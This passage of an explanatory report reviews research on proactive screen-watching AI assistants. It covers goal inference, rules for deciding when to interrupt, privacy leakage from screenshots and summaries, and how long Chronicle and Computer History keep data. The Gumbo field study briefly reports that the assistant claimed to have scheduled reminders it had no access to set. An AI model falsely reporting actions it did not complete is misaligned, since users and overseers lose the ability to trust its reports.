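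### Motives and feelings

Tempo shows that a model can use ordinary activity to infer personal concerns that need not be mentioned on the screen. Over several days, one of the researchers watched classical music on YouTube, ordered food, looked into health-monitoring services and followed election news in messages. Tempo grouped these activities under "Managing homesickness and cultural identity" and inferred a long-term goal of staying close to family while coping with the isolation of living abroad.

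Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and then rated the goals it inferred on a scale from −3 to +3. They gave 80% of these goals a positive rating for accuracy. A version that inferred goals directly from observations, without grouping the activities first, got 79%.

Sapkota and colleagues had also asked participants beforehand to describe their roles, routines and priorities. Including these answers made little difference to accuracy, but it raised the share of inferred goals rated positively for fitting people's priorities from 73% to 87%. However, Tempo sometimes gave the self-description so much weight that it treated ordinary actions as proof of a major goal. One participant pointed out, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer."

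Better models won't remove all such errors. Someone who compares house prices and looks up schools in another city may want a stable home for a growing family, or to leave a place where they no longer feel they belong. Sapkota and colleagues argue that more data can't always show which motive is the real one, so the user has to be able to correct the system. In Tempo, users can rewrite a goal, merge it with another, or remove the activities behind it, and the model must apply those changes from then on.

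Zhao and colleagues compared inferred motives with GUM's more factual propositions. Nine people gave 174 ratings, again from −3 to +3. The motives averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, and the propositions averaged −0.37. For accuracy, the motives averaged 1.30 and the propositions 1.72. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the added depth did not reduce accuracy. But with only nine people, the study could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy.

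People may also agree with a description of their character because it would fit many others. One statement counted as accurate was that a participant pursued many commitments without a single clear focus. Plenty of students would agree with that, whatever was on their screens. One person in GUM's email study praised it by saying, "People should use this instead of asking for zodiac signs or MBTIs" (the MBTI is a popular personality test), but horoscopes also feel accurate to many readers. A good check would be to mix in statements written about other participants and see whether people rated those lower, but none of these three studies did so.

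Some of the inferred motives were wrong or exaggerated. The system of Zhao and colleagues inferred that one woman browsed social media and booked personal appointments when she felt pressure at work, but she rejected this explanation. Another participant called some of the statements "dramatized". A third agreed that the time he spent cooking with friends competed with his research. He didn't agree that this was a bad thing, but the inference still made him wonder, "do I have a problem?"

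Correct statements could also be unwelcome. In its screen study, GUM inferred that one participant was struggling to fix bugs in a research project and that another might be stressed by unread emails, and participants confirmed both statements. The first found such statements judgmental, while the second felt "so validated". In the email study, GUM concluded from delivery orders that someone valued convenience and was willing to pay for it. Even a mild remark like that could be uncomfortable to read. One participant said of a proposition that it wasn't wrong, but "it feels kind of weird seeing this in writing".

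Shaikh and colleagues suggest that the bluntness may come from their prompt, which asks for truthful assessments, and that an assistant needs to know where the user is struggling in order to help. One participant wanted to see only the suggestions, with all propositions about ability hidden, even true ones. Hiding them would spare the user's feelings, but the propositions would still be in the store, and the user could not correct the false ones.

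## How the assistant decides when to help

An assistant that infers the user needs a suit for a wedding still has to decide whether to mention it. The user may be in the middle of writing a difficult paragraph, or may have already rented a suit on their phone. Chronicle mostly avoided this problem by waiting for a prompt. Gumbo, the assistant built on GUM, makes suggestions unprompted, so it needs a rule for when a suggestion justifies an interruption.

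Whenever GUM adds a proposition, Gumbo retrieves related ones and has Llama write five suggestions, such as searching for cheap suit rentals in Chicago. Llama also estimates four numbers for each suggestion:

- P, the chance that the user would find the suggestion useful
- B, the benefit if it is useful
- C_FP, the cost of a needless interruption (a false positive)
- C_FN, the cost of a missed chance to help (a false negative)

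Shaikh and colleagues combine these numbers with a method that Eric Horvitz, one of GUM's designers, proposed in 1999. It compares the expected value of two options:

interrupting: P × B − (1 − P) × C_FP

staying silent: −P × C_FN

Silence costs nothing if the suggestion would have been useless, so the second expression has only one term. Gumbo should interrupt when the first expression is larger than the second. Moving every term that contains P to one side gives

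P × (B + C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP

and dividing by the bracket gives the threshold:

P > C_FP / (B + C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose the suit search has a benefit of 5, a needless interruption has a harm of 3, and a missed chance has a harm of 2. The threshold is 3 / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.3. If P is 0.4, interrupting is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2 and silence is worth −0.8, so Gumbo makes the suggestion. If P is 0.2, interrupting is worth −1.4 and silence is worth −0.4, so Gumbo stays silent.

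With these numbers, interrupting has a positive expected value only when P is above 0.375. Between 0.3 and 0.375, Gumbo still interrupts because staying silent has an even lower expected value. That makes sense for a registration deadline, where missing it does harm. In the suit search, silence mainly loses the user the benefit of the help, which B already includes. If Llama's estimate of C_FN includes that benefit again, the threshold will be too low.

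The rule also depends on Llama's estimate of how disruptive an interruption would be for this user at this moment (C_FP). If Llama sets C_FP to 1 instead of 3, the threshold drops from 0.3 to 0.125. Shaikh and colleagues tested how well GUM's confidence scores for propositions matched the truth, but those tests did not cover the four numbers in this rule.

### Why Gumbo also needed a rate limit

Too many suggestions still passed the threshold. The assistant applies the rule to each suggestion separately, so if all five suggestions about the wedding have a P of 0.4, all five pass, even though the fifth interruption in a minute is more annoying than the first.

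Shaikh and colleagues therefore limited Gumbo to one suggestion per minute, using a standard method called a token bucket. Gumbo gains tokens at a fixed rate, uses one for each suggestion, and cannot show a suggestion when it has none left. This prevents bursts but still allows 480 suggestions in an eight-hour day.

Another solution would be to raise C_FP for each recent suggestion. At a C_FP of 7, the threshold for the suit search would be 7/14, or 0.5. The assistant could still make an urgent suggestion while delaying a marginal one, which a fixed limit doesn't allow.

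### Five days with Gumbo

The five people who ran GUM on their own computers also tried Gumbo. It recorded silently for the first 24 hours and made suggestions for the other four days. Participants rated 25% of the suggestions 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, and two of the five wanted to keep using the system.

Some of the best suggestions drew on many parts of the record. One participant received a plan for moving across the country that accounted for the roommate, the budget and the move-in date, although half the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. Other good suggestions needed much less context. Someone switching to Gmail got instructions for turning on notifications, and a single screenshot might have been enough for that.

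Gumbo also tries to carry out its suggestions if the action is reversible. Participants labelled about 21% of the suggestions as on the right track but unsuccessfully executed. In one case, Gumbo reported scheduling reminders for a basketball game, but it had no access to the notification system. Other suggestions came too late, when the user was finishing the task or had already finished it.

This is encouraging for a first trial but weak evidence. The participants were the researchers' acquaintances or people those acquaintances knew. Nobody tried a version without screen capture or with a different rule for interrupting, so the study can't show how much the screen capture or the rule contributed.

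Other research suggests that the costs in Gumbo's rule depend on the person and the type of help. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a field study, 15 programmers spent five days using a coding assistant that made unprompted suggestions. They differed widely in how much initiative they wanted from it. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), people rated agents in written scenarios. They were more tolerant of an agent that made a suggestion when they wanted it to act than of one that acted when they wanted only a suggestion. Acting without approval should therefore have a higher C_FP in Gumbo's rule than making a suggestion.

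### Learning from accepted and dismissed help

Coco, the desktop assistant built by Shao and colleagues, learns when to help from the user's reactions, without explicitly estimating the downsides of helping or not helping. A model called the observer receives recent screenshots and summaries of earlier activity. It describes what the user is doing, guesses their goal, gives a reason for or against helping, and answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, a second agent prepares the help.

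Coco treats a decision to offer help as correct if the user engages with the offer and as wrong if the user rejects it. These signals alone would teach the observer to stay silent, because users can't reject an offer it never makes. Coco therefore also searches its record for missed chances, such as times when the user repeated the same operation, got stuck or opened a chatbot. It counts a missed chance only if at least three observations support it and the user's need was foreseeable at the moment when Coco could have offered help.

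The model then corrects its wrong decisions, and Coco learns from the corrected examples in one of two ways. Prompt evolution turns them into written rules for the observer's prompt. LoRA, a common training method, uses them to adjust a small set of weights added to the model.

One of the researchers used Coco with prompt evolution for a week, and its rules became more specific. By the second day, Coco had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant help was welcome. By the fifth, it had learned to help when the researcher was filling in a TODO but not when scrolling through the document. By the seventh, it also distinguished between writing missing text and inserting material that the researcher had already checked and preferred to handle alone.

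Shao and colleagues score such decisions with F1, the measure used in the InvisibleMentor test, which combines precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of Coco's offers that the user wanted, and recall is how often Coco offered help when the user wanted it.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a user wants help at 10 moments and Coco makes 8 offers, 4 of them at those moments, precision is 50%, recall is 40%, and F1 is 0.44. Macro F1 is the plain average of several F1 scores, here one for each type of user.

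The users in the main test were simulated. Shao and colleagues took 108 recorded sessions from an existing set of computer tasks and used the language model Kimi-K2.6 to label when each of four invented personas would want help. They kept only the labels that were the same in two further runs, and people reviewed the positive ones. Across three models, the observer's macro F1 rose from 0.12–0.19 before adaptation to 0.35–0.48 after adaptation with the better method for each model.

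Even with these gains, two of the three adapted models scored lower than an assistant that offered help at every moment would. The personas' labels imply that such an assistant would have a macro F1 of about 0.44. The table compares constant offers with the best result, which came from Qwen 3.5 9B with prompt evolution.

| Persona | Share of test moments when help is wanted | F1 before adaptation | F1 after adaptation | F1 if always offering help |
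|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation first | 42% | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Eager hands-on | 81% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Learning-oriented | 4% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Reserved drafts | 13% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average (macro F1) | | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The adapted model beat constant offers only for the learning-oriented persona, and it had done just as well for that persona before adaptation.

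F1 partly explains this result, because it does not count the times a model correctly stays silent. A model that always offered help would interrupt the user every time help was unwanted. The adapted model did so about 25% of those times, up from 5% before adaptation. Its accuracy, which does count correct silences, rose from 65% to 78%. But always offering help to the eager persona and never to the other three would be right 81% of the time. The model may have learned mainly how often each persona wants help, and little about when they want it.

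Shao and colleagues also had ten people use Coco for a week in their everyday work. Macro F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. On the first day, the score was zero for six people because Coco made no suggestions they found helpful. All six later received suggestions they found helpful.

This is better evidence than the simulated labels because it uses real reactions, but the score is only approximate. Coco's offer counted as correct if the user gave it a thumbs-up, and as false if the user gave it a thumbs-down or dismissed it unread. A need counted as missed only if the user then asked for help, so the score leaves out missed needs that users never mentioned.

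The score could therefore rise without better timing. If Coco makes five good offers and five bad ones while the user makes ten requests, F1 is 0.40. If the offers stay the same but the user makes only five requests, perhaps because the novelty has worn off, F1 rises to 0.50. A comparison group using Coco without adaptation would have helped separate these effects.

### Predicting the next action

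An assistant could also predict what the user is about to do and offer to do it for them. LongNAP, a model that Shaikh and colleagues trained on a month of phone screenshots, makes such predictions. The screenshots, from March and April 2021, cover about 1,800 hours of use. A vision-language model turned them into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions.

LongNAP receives a person's last 16 actions and predicts the next 8. An action lasts about 15 seconds on average, so the model uses roughly four minutes of activity to predict the next two. During training, another language model scores each prediction by comparing it with what the person did, and LongNAP learns from the score.

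The share of predictions with at least one good match rose from 17.1% with one attempt to 36.3% with 20. LongNAP's average similarity score was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for Gemini 3.0 Flash, a stronger general model that was given examples from the person's history but not trained on it.

That is a real advance in prediction, but the accuracy is still low for an assistant that interrupts. Even if people wanted help with every action LongNAP predicted correctly, P would average only 0.17, or 0.26 for its most confident predictions, both below the threshold of 0.3 in the suit example. People also do many things they wouldn't want an assistant to do for them, such as watching a video. Shaikh and colleagues point out that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want a model that helps them do it.

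### Predicting when people turn to AI

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can predict when a person needs help and what kind. It uses recordings of more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, with a screenshot every second, divided into 28,528 events. In about a quarter of these events, the person was using an AI tool, and the benchmark treats those as the moments when an assistant should have offered help.

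This avoids simulated users, but someone who opens a chatbot doesn't necessarily want to be interrupted, and may prefer to write their own question. People might also welcome an offer of help when they hadn't thought to ask, but the benchmark counts those offers as mistakes.

Tang and colleagues deliberately made the timing test hard by choosing moments without AI use that resemble those with it. About half of the test cases are positive. Among models that were only prompted, without special training or long-term memory, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most accurate, at 64.4%. Several models labeled almost every case positive. Labeling every case positive would give an F1 of about 67% on this test, so their F1 scores of 66% to 70% are not very informative.

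Predicting the kind of help was even harder. The best result from prompting alone was 38.2% across 16 categories. Looking up information made up 35% of AI use in the full dataset, so always guessing that category would do nearly as well if the test set had a similar mix.

Training Llama 3.1 8B on 741 examples of real behaviour raised its timing accuracy from 57.3% to 74.0%. The same number of synthetic examples raised it to only 62.1%. Tang and colleagues also found that people used AI in bursts separated by long gaps, while a language model deciding at the same points in time spread its requests much more evenly. This is another reason to be cautious about Coco's benchmark, where a language model decided when the user wanted help.

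### Whether cheaper context would do as well

None of these studies tests the same assistant with the same people, once with continuous screen capture and once with only their chat history or the files they choose to supply. *FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes close because it collected both kinds of context. For a month, 95 Android users wrote down what they intended to do on their phones and then did it while an app recorded the steps. Models had to guess each user's current intention.

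The models received up to 20 of the person's earlier intentions, which are much like past requests to a chatbot, along with the first few screenshots of the current activity and details such as the time and the person's occupation. The best model without extra training succeeded 12.8% of the time, compared with 30.3% for people. Because the models received the intentions and screenshots together, these figures don't show how much the screenshots added.

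Several experiments compared a longer record of activity with a shorter one. When Shao and colleagues gave Coco's observer only the recent screenshots, without the stored context, its macro F1 fell by 0.02 to 0.10 with prompt evolution and by 0.02 to 0.17 with LoRA. Removing LongNAP's search of the person's past lowered its score from 0.38 to 0.32 in a test on five people, though it made almost no difference for two of them. In ProAgentBench, models predicted the kind of help better with a longer history but gained little beyond five minutes.

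A longer record seems to help, but it doesn't have to consist of screenshots. The most effective long-term memory in ProAgentBench stored app names, words from window titles, and how often people had used AI in each app. It raised average timing accuracy from 53.7% to 60.1%. A simple activity log could supply most of that information. Replacing the text of the current screen with a screenshot didn't consistently help, and it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-Plus from 53.0% to 50.6%. Newer models may get more from the image.

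An assistant may also need only a small part of the record at any one time. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested whether phone agents followed preferences they could infer from a user's history. One model's score rose from 35% with no history to 63% with the 50 most relevant events, and providing the full history didn't raise it further. This is a good reason to send the model less, but software can't always predict which 50 events will matter, so it may still have to store many more.

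A brief look at the screen can be enough for some tasks. In *Just-In-Time Objectives*, Lam, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) had a model infer the user's immediate goal from a screenshot or a short stretch of browsing and tailor its answer to that goal. In an experiment, 205 people preferred these answers 66% to 71% of the time over those from a standard model given the same screenshot. The improvement therefore came from stating the goal explicitly, not from capturing more data.

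An assistant that watches only the browser may also see enough to help with searching. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) compared a week without suggestions with two weeks in which an assistant offered them. Participants accepted 36.4% of the suggestions, and their average search session fell from 6.8 queries to 5.2. The study had no separate control group, so some of the change could be due to participants doing different tasks in different weeks.

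If the assistant knows which file matters, it can read the file directly. In *HALO* (2026), people judged proactive help acceptable 59.0% of the time when the agent had read text from local files or records from a database, and 40.8% when it hadn't. Adjusting for the situation and the model reduced the difference to about 9 percentage points. This supports OpenAI's approach of using Chronicle to find a source and then opening it, but *HALO* didn't test whether an agent needs screen captures to find the right file.

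Asking the user may be the easiest way for an assistant to get missing information. In *iPrefBench*, agents followed users' preferences substantially better when they had to check for missing information and ask about it before starting a task. Giving them more history barely helped with preferences that only the user could supply. But questions interrupt the user, so an assistant that asks unprompted still has to weigh the value of each question against the disruption.

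## What sensitive information the captures reveal

A capture contains everything on the screen, although an assistant helping with an annual report needs only the draft and perhaps the payroll spreadsheet. Passwords and API keys, which are strings of characters that let a program use a paid or private service, can do harm fastest. Most login forms hide a password behind dots, but people also keep passwords and keys in notes, setup emails and command-line windows, where anyone can read them. Whoever obtains an API key can use it until the owner replaces it.

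Captures can expose information that, unlike a password, can't be replaced after it leaks. This includes documents that belong to an employer or client, such as the terms of an unannounced takeover, and the user's own test results, bank balances and tax forms. Private messages expose the person who wrote them as well as the person reading them. Many screens also show facts about people who don't know the software is running, such as colleagues' salaries in a payroll spreadsheet.

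Research on screenshots covers personal data much better than company secrets. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels the private parts of several thousand screenshots, using categories from the EU's data protection law, which protects individuals. It rates names, bank card numbers and precise locations as high risk, chat content, browsing history and company names as medium, and other text from a private file as low. A secret product plan that names nobody would therefore count as low risk, though it could be the most damaging thing on the screen for the employer. The privacy check that Sapkota and colleagues use has separate labels for banking credentials, health information and personal communications, but only one, "work activity", for everything the user does at work.

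### Incidental exposure

*CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates incidental exposure with a phone agent asked to send a beach photo to Bob. The agent needs to find Bob and the photo, but its screenshots also show recent contacts, previews of other people's messages, and unrelated photos and files.

Shen and colleagues measured how much screenshots reveal by planting private details in 28 phone tasks, and they did not score anything the task itself required. In the tasks that the agent completed, the weighted leakage rate was 0.766, so most of the planted material could leak through the screenshots. Protecting only the text lowered the rate slightly, to 0.752. Faces, photos, health widgets and shopping recommendations can reveal a lot even when the screen shows no sensitive words.

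A notification can reveal more than the task on the screen because it may come from any part of the user's life. It also gives the main point in a few words, usually with the sender's name. For example, a message from a clinic might appear while the user is editing an annual report. The report may be public in a month, but the user may not have told anyone about the clinic. Browser tab titles can also include the name of an illness or a job advertisement, even if the user never opens those tabs during the capture. Keeping work and private life on separate computers would help, but all 14 participants in the study by Sapkota and colleagues used the same Mac for both.

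Passive capture makes incidental material harder to filter out. Software given a specific task, such as sending Bob a photo, can at least check whether a message from someone else is relevant to that task. An assistant that records all day has no such task to check against, and the user may ask about that message the next day.

### How much a model can extract

*PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a study of phone agents, provides one of the most detailed measurements of what screenshots reveal. The researchers had an agent carry out everyday tasks, such as adding a contact, ordering food or posting a photo, in 16 Android apps. They invented 50 people, each with 25 private attributes, including a phone number, an occupation, a medical profile and spending patterns. Each run produced about 11 screenshots, in which the researchers planted 7 to 10 of one person's attributes, for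 a total of 2,960 items across 320 runs.

The researchers planted about two thirds of the items by setting up the phone or app beforehand, and used an image model to add the rest to the screenshots. Five vision-language models then listed the private information they found on each screenshot and used their lists to fill in a profile of the user. GPT-5-mini, one of the five, also marked the answers. It only had to decide whether each answer matched the known one, and it agreed with human markers in 98.5% of 400 cases.

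The table shows the share of planted items each model found and the share of profile attributes it got right when asked to reason step by step.

| Model | Planted items found | All profile attributes | Explicit attributes | Inferred attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 43.8% | 40.1% | 58.9% | 25.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2% | 47.6% | 62.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 75.4% | 56.2% | 81.7% | 37.0% |
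| GLM-4.5V | 70.7% | 60.3% | 76.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.5% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 59.1% |

When the models could refine the profile over several rounds, the two best inferred 62.1% and 71.2% of the attributes. The finding that models can infer about 60–70% of a profile is based on these results. It refers to the share of attributes, not the share of people whose profiles were completed.

Elsewhere in the paper, Cen and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini found 74.7% of planted items instead of 82.5%, and they don't explain the difference. The higher figure is probably right, because GPT-5-mini found 82.9% of the items planted through the phone and 81.7% of those painted in, which gives a weighted average of 82.5%. The lower set of figures also gives GLM-4.5V an overall score of 63.4%, which is impossible because it is below the model's scores for both explicit items (79.7%) and inferred ones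 (63.9%).

Neither score counts false alarms. A model that found every planted item and made up twenty more would still score 100% for extraction. The results therefore show how much true information a model can obtain, but not how reliable its list is.

### Reading a fact and inferring one

Some attributes are explicit, meaning they appear directly on the screen, such as a phone number on a profile page. The model has to infer others, such as income from past orders or interests from the icons of installed apps.

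Captures that look harmless on their own can also reveal sensitive information when combined. Suppose one capture shows a map of a hospital car park, another shows a calendar with every Thursday afternoon blocked out, and a third shows a search for food that settles the stomach. Together they suggest that the user is having a course of treatment. A filter that checked each capture separately might find nothing to remove. The guess could be wrong, since the user might be driving a relative to the hospital.

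All five models were worse at inferring attributes than at reading them. In the profiles, the gap was 33 percentage points for the smallest model, 45 for the larger Qwen model and 24 for GPT-5-mini. Cen and colleagues conclude that the gap narrows as models get better, but here it doesn't narrow steadily. The prompts also told the models not to guess. Someone who asked for guesses might get more true information, but also more false information.

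The models' accuracy varied widely by category. GPT-5-mini got names, genders, phone numbers and email addresses right 87–93% of the time, and card details and income level 82–88% of the time. Accuracy on social attributes such as occupation was only 62–67%, even with the best models. For health attributes, it was 73–90% where the screen gave clear visual cues and 20–54% where it gave only indirect ones. Most models got fewer than half of the users' habits and preferences right, and in some categories the rate fell to 15–20%.

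Sixteen participants viewed the same kind of screenshots from runs of the agent and rated how exposed each type of information was. The models correctly inferred 32% of the attributes that participants considered safe or weren't sure about. Cen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that users underestimate the risk. But 32% is less than half of GPT-5-mini's usual rate, so the participants were also partly right about which attributes were harder to infer.

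### Whether the profile grows over time

The main worry about passive capture is that small clues add up over months. Cen and colleagues ran several related tests, but none settles the question.

In one test, the models built a profile from the same run five times and could see their earlier answers. The smallest model improved from 33.7% to 52.3%, and GPT-5-mini gained 8.2 points. Because the screenshots were the same each time, this mainly shows that reviewing the same screenshots again helps. Another test, closer to real use, combined runs from different apps as if they belonged to one person. The profiles became more complete with each added app, but Cen and colleagues don't report by how much.

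The third test followed each of the 50 invented people through four tasks and changed about three of their habits or preferences between tasks. GPT-5-mini got 68.3% of the changed attributes right and 71.4% of the whole profile. It started afresh with each task, so the test measures whether a model can keep a profile current, not whether it learns more from a longer record. The 71.4% is surprisingly high because it amounts to about 18 of 25 attributes from a single task, while each task in the main test contained only 7 to 10. Either these screenshots showed much more about the person than those in the main test, or the model guessed well.

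These profiles would be easier to guess than those of real people, who are less consistent. Cen and colleagues chose a few core attributes for each person and had a language model fill in the rest to match, for example by fitting income to occupation. Another language model could then use the same stereotypes to infer some attributes from others. However, GPT-5-mini's success didn't depend on planted details. On unaltered screenshots with naturally occurring private details, it found 81.2% of the items and got 72.4% of the profile right.

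The results could be higher or lower on a desktop than on a phone, because a desktop shows more windows at once and more text from work, but the text is smaller and the screen is more cluttered. The agent's runs were also short, and the researchers removed failed actions and unexpected pop-ups, both of which would be common in a person's full day of work. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably extract more.

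### Recognising private content on a desktop

The GUIGuard-Bench screenshots are closer to passive desktop capture, although they too come from agents. They cover 241 real tasks, 106 of them on a Linux PC and the rest on Android. People marked each private region in the 4,080 screenshots, and Wang and colleagues tested whether eight models could find the same regions.

| Average result for eight models | Android | PC |
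|---|---|---|
| Correctly says whether a screenshot contains anything private | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Finds a given private item | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Finds it and correctly labels its risk, its category and whether the task needs it | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The 13.5% depends on how precisely models located text as well as whether they could read it, so it doesn't show that desktop captures are hard to read. To find an item, a model had to give its text and draw a box around it. The overlap between that box and the correct one had to be at least 60% of the area the two covered together. A box of the right size that sits too high or too low by a quarter of its height has an overlap of 0.75/1.25, or 60%. For a line of text 20 pixels high, an error of more than 5 pixels therefore counts as a miss, even if the model read every word.

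Software that covers private details before it sends a capture needs this precision because a misplaced box leaves part of the text visible, but someone who only wants the text does not. PriMobiBench did not require it, which is probably one reason its extraction rates are so much higher.

The categories that users might most want to protect were among the hardest to find. Across both platforms, the model Qwen3.5 found 11.1% of basic identity details but only 5.1% of items on health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. People don't fully agree on what is private. When ten annotators independently marked the same tasks, their agreement was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

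### What remains in a text summary

Many assistants delete the captures and keep only text summaries. This can protect a password, because a thief needs every character of it and a summary such as "the user logged in to the company's server" includes none. But a diagnosis or a merger is just as sensitive when paraphrased. "The user is revising the terms for buying a competitor, to be announced in March" reveals the planned acquisition even though it omits the price and every name in the contract.

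Some systems keep the passwords they capture. *MIRIX* (Wang and Chen, 2025) describes an assistant that takes a screenshot every 1.5 seconds and updates its memory about once a minute. One part of that memory, the Knowledge Vault, stores passwords, API keys, addresses and contact details word for word because the assistant may need them later. Another part can store whole documents. Wang and Chen restrict access to the most sensitive entries. The newer *MIRIX-2.0* (2026) still has the vault, and its developers warn that it doesn't replace consent and access control.

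A system can also keep such details by accident. *CanaryBench* (2026), a test of summaries of chatbot conversations, notes that a summary made by copying sentences also copies any email addresses or phone numbers in them. *LightMem-Ego* (2026), which describes a memory system for wearable cameras, says future versions should keep out of long-term memory any private details that merely happened to be in view.

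No published study appears to have planted known secrets in screen captures and counted how many survive in the stored summaries. The closest is a privacy test of GUM by Shaikh and colleagues, which used email. Its 18 participants reviewed 180 propositions and flagged seven, or about 4%, as violating their privacy preferences. None of the 180 quoted a card number, phone number or address, but some named people. One participant found it "a little surprising" to see friends mentioned by name.

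That is a fairly good result, but GUM had filtered the emails for privacy before writing the propositions. The participants also judged by their own preferences, and nobody asked the friends about theirs.

PriMobiBench's results are less reassuring. The models had to build their profiles from the text they had already extracted, without looking at the screenshots again. Of the explicit facts they had extracted, 93–96% ended up correctly in the profile, as did 54–85% of the inferred ones. An ordinary summary would probably retain less, since these models knew which attributes to fill in. The screenshots were also still in the same conversation, so the models may not have relied on the text alone.

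In *Activity Frames*, Iyamu (2026) measured how useful summaries of real screen activity are, using a record of one professional's work. An agent given only a language model's summary of the day correctly answered 66–80% of questions about it, and anyone else who obtained the summary could answer the same questions. The score rose to 98.4% when the agent used a log made by Iyamu's own method, which uses no model and leaves out typed text by default. The log lists apps, websites and times. A sample entry shows 18 minutes on LinkedIn with a search for people, one person's profile and a company's page, which could be enough to reveal that someone is looking for a new job.

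Telling the model to leave out personal details only partly helps. In *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024) found that models summarising medical and legal documents often included identifying details even when told not to. Doctors were much better at leaving them out. But even a properly anonymous summary in their data begins, "The patient was admitted with a bowel obstruction". That wording protects a patient whose file is open on a doctor's screen, but not users reading their own hospital letters, because the summary is stored in a record of their own activity.

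Users can check for such entries only if the assistant shows them everything it has stored. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested this with chats instead of captures. They told five commercial assistants about invented people, then questioned the assistants to find out what they had kept, which included health details. The memories that users could view contained about 20% fewer personal attributes than the assistants had stored. A user could therefore find no diagnosis in the visible list even though the assistant had stored one.

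## What reaches the model provider and how long it is kept

Unlike Recall, Chronicle relied on a model on the provider's servers, so whatever the model needed had to leave the Mac.

### A confidential document in Chronicle

Chronicle saves screen captures in a temporary folder on the user's Mac and periodically starts a temporary Codex session on OpenAI's servers to summarise recent activity. According to OpenAI, that session can process selected screenshots, the text OCR extracted from them, timing information, and local file paths. If a consultant had been working on a client's draft terms for buying a competitor, the session could process screenshots of the draft and the text in them.

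OpenAI could therefore receive the draft both as a picture and as text. Even a file path such as "Clients/Northgate/Harlow purchase/final terms.docx" could reveal the buyer, the target and the stage of the deal. The word "selected" implies that some captures never left the Mac, but OpenAI's documentation gives no rule for the selection and no indication that Chronicle held back sensitive frames.

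OpenAI said it did not store the screenshots on its servers after processing, unless the law required it to, and did not train models on them. Taken literally, this statement covers only the images. OpenAI may have treated the OCR text and file paths the same way, since they went through the same temporary session, but it made no separate promise about them. For a written document, the OCR text contains nearly everything a reader could learn from the screenshot.

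Chronicle deleted captures after six hours only while the feature was running. If the consultant quit the app at six in the evening, that afternoon's captures of the draft could still be in the temporary folder the next morning.

The memory file lasted longer, staying on the Mac until she edited or deleted it. It might contain a sentence about the draft, such as "The user is revising the terms for buying a competitor, to be announced in March". If she asked Codex a week later to help plan her month, Codex could add that sentence to the prompt, which would send it to OpenAI again as part of an ordinary session. OpenAI ruled out training on the screenshot of the draft, but said it might use the contents of ordinary sessions to improve its models if her ChatGPT settings allowed this.

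The sentence could also spread to other files. OpenAI's *Memories* explains that Codex can turn useful context from earlier conversations into new memory files. A detail from Chronicle's file could pass into a conversation about the consultant's schedule and from there into a second file. Deleting the first file would then leave the conversation and the second file in place. Users can prevent this by setting a conversation not to use existing memories or not to contribute to new ones.

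Codex also redacts secrets from the memories it generates, though OpenAI advises users to review the files before sharing them. Redaction probably works best for passwords and API keys, which often have a recognisable form. A planned takeover described in ordinary words would be much harder to detect.

### What changed with Computer History

Computer History sends OpenAI a log of events instead of pictures. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT's new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*, which quotes OpenAI's documentation, reports that the raw event files stay on the Mac in the ChatGPT app's data container for up to 48 hours, while the memory files stay there until the user deletes them. OpenAI processes the event files on its servers to write the summaries and says it does not keep the event files afterwards. IT Brief Australia reports the same legal exception as for Chronicle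 and says OpenAI promises not to train on the event files.

| | Chronicle | Computer History |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to OpenAI to write summaries | Selected screenshots, OCR text, timings, file paths | Clicks, typing and other events, with accessibility text |
| Raw record on the Mac | Six hours, while the feature ran | Up to 48 hours |
| Raw record on OpenAI's servers | Screenshots not stored after processing, unless the law requires it | Event files not stored after processing, unless the law requires it |
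| Training on the raw record | Ruled out for screenshots | Ruled out for event files |
| Memory file on the Mac | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it |
| Training on memory contents used in a later chat | If the user's settings allow it | If the user's settings allow it |

The raw record can therefore stay on the Mac eight times as long as before. At the pace of the forensic test that Kaspersky cites, two eight-hour days would produce about 28,000 events. The Mac may hold far fewer at any one time, because Kaspersky also reports that the app deletes events after summarising them.

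Events can also reach OpenAI when ChatGPT uses a memory in a later chat. According to IT Brief Australia, ChatGPT may then include related interaction events as well as the summary. OpenAI may train on that chat if the user's settings allow it, so the promise not to train on event files doesn't cover event details that end up in chats.

The chat is also kept longer than the session that wrote the summary. According to Kaspersky, OpenAI stores summaries used in a conversation under the same rules as the rest of the chat. If the consultant deletes a Codex chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* lists exceptions for security, safety and legal needs, and for conversations that OpenAI may use for training and has already separated from the user's account. To remove information about the takeover from every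 place she controls, she would have to delete the memory file and each chat that used it.

A screenshot that a user deliberately adds to a chat can also stay on OpenAI's servers longer than Chronicle's background captures, even if Chronicle captured the same content many times. According to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, the company treats a screenshot taken within a chat like any other uploaded file.

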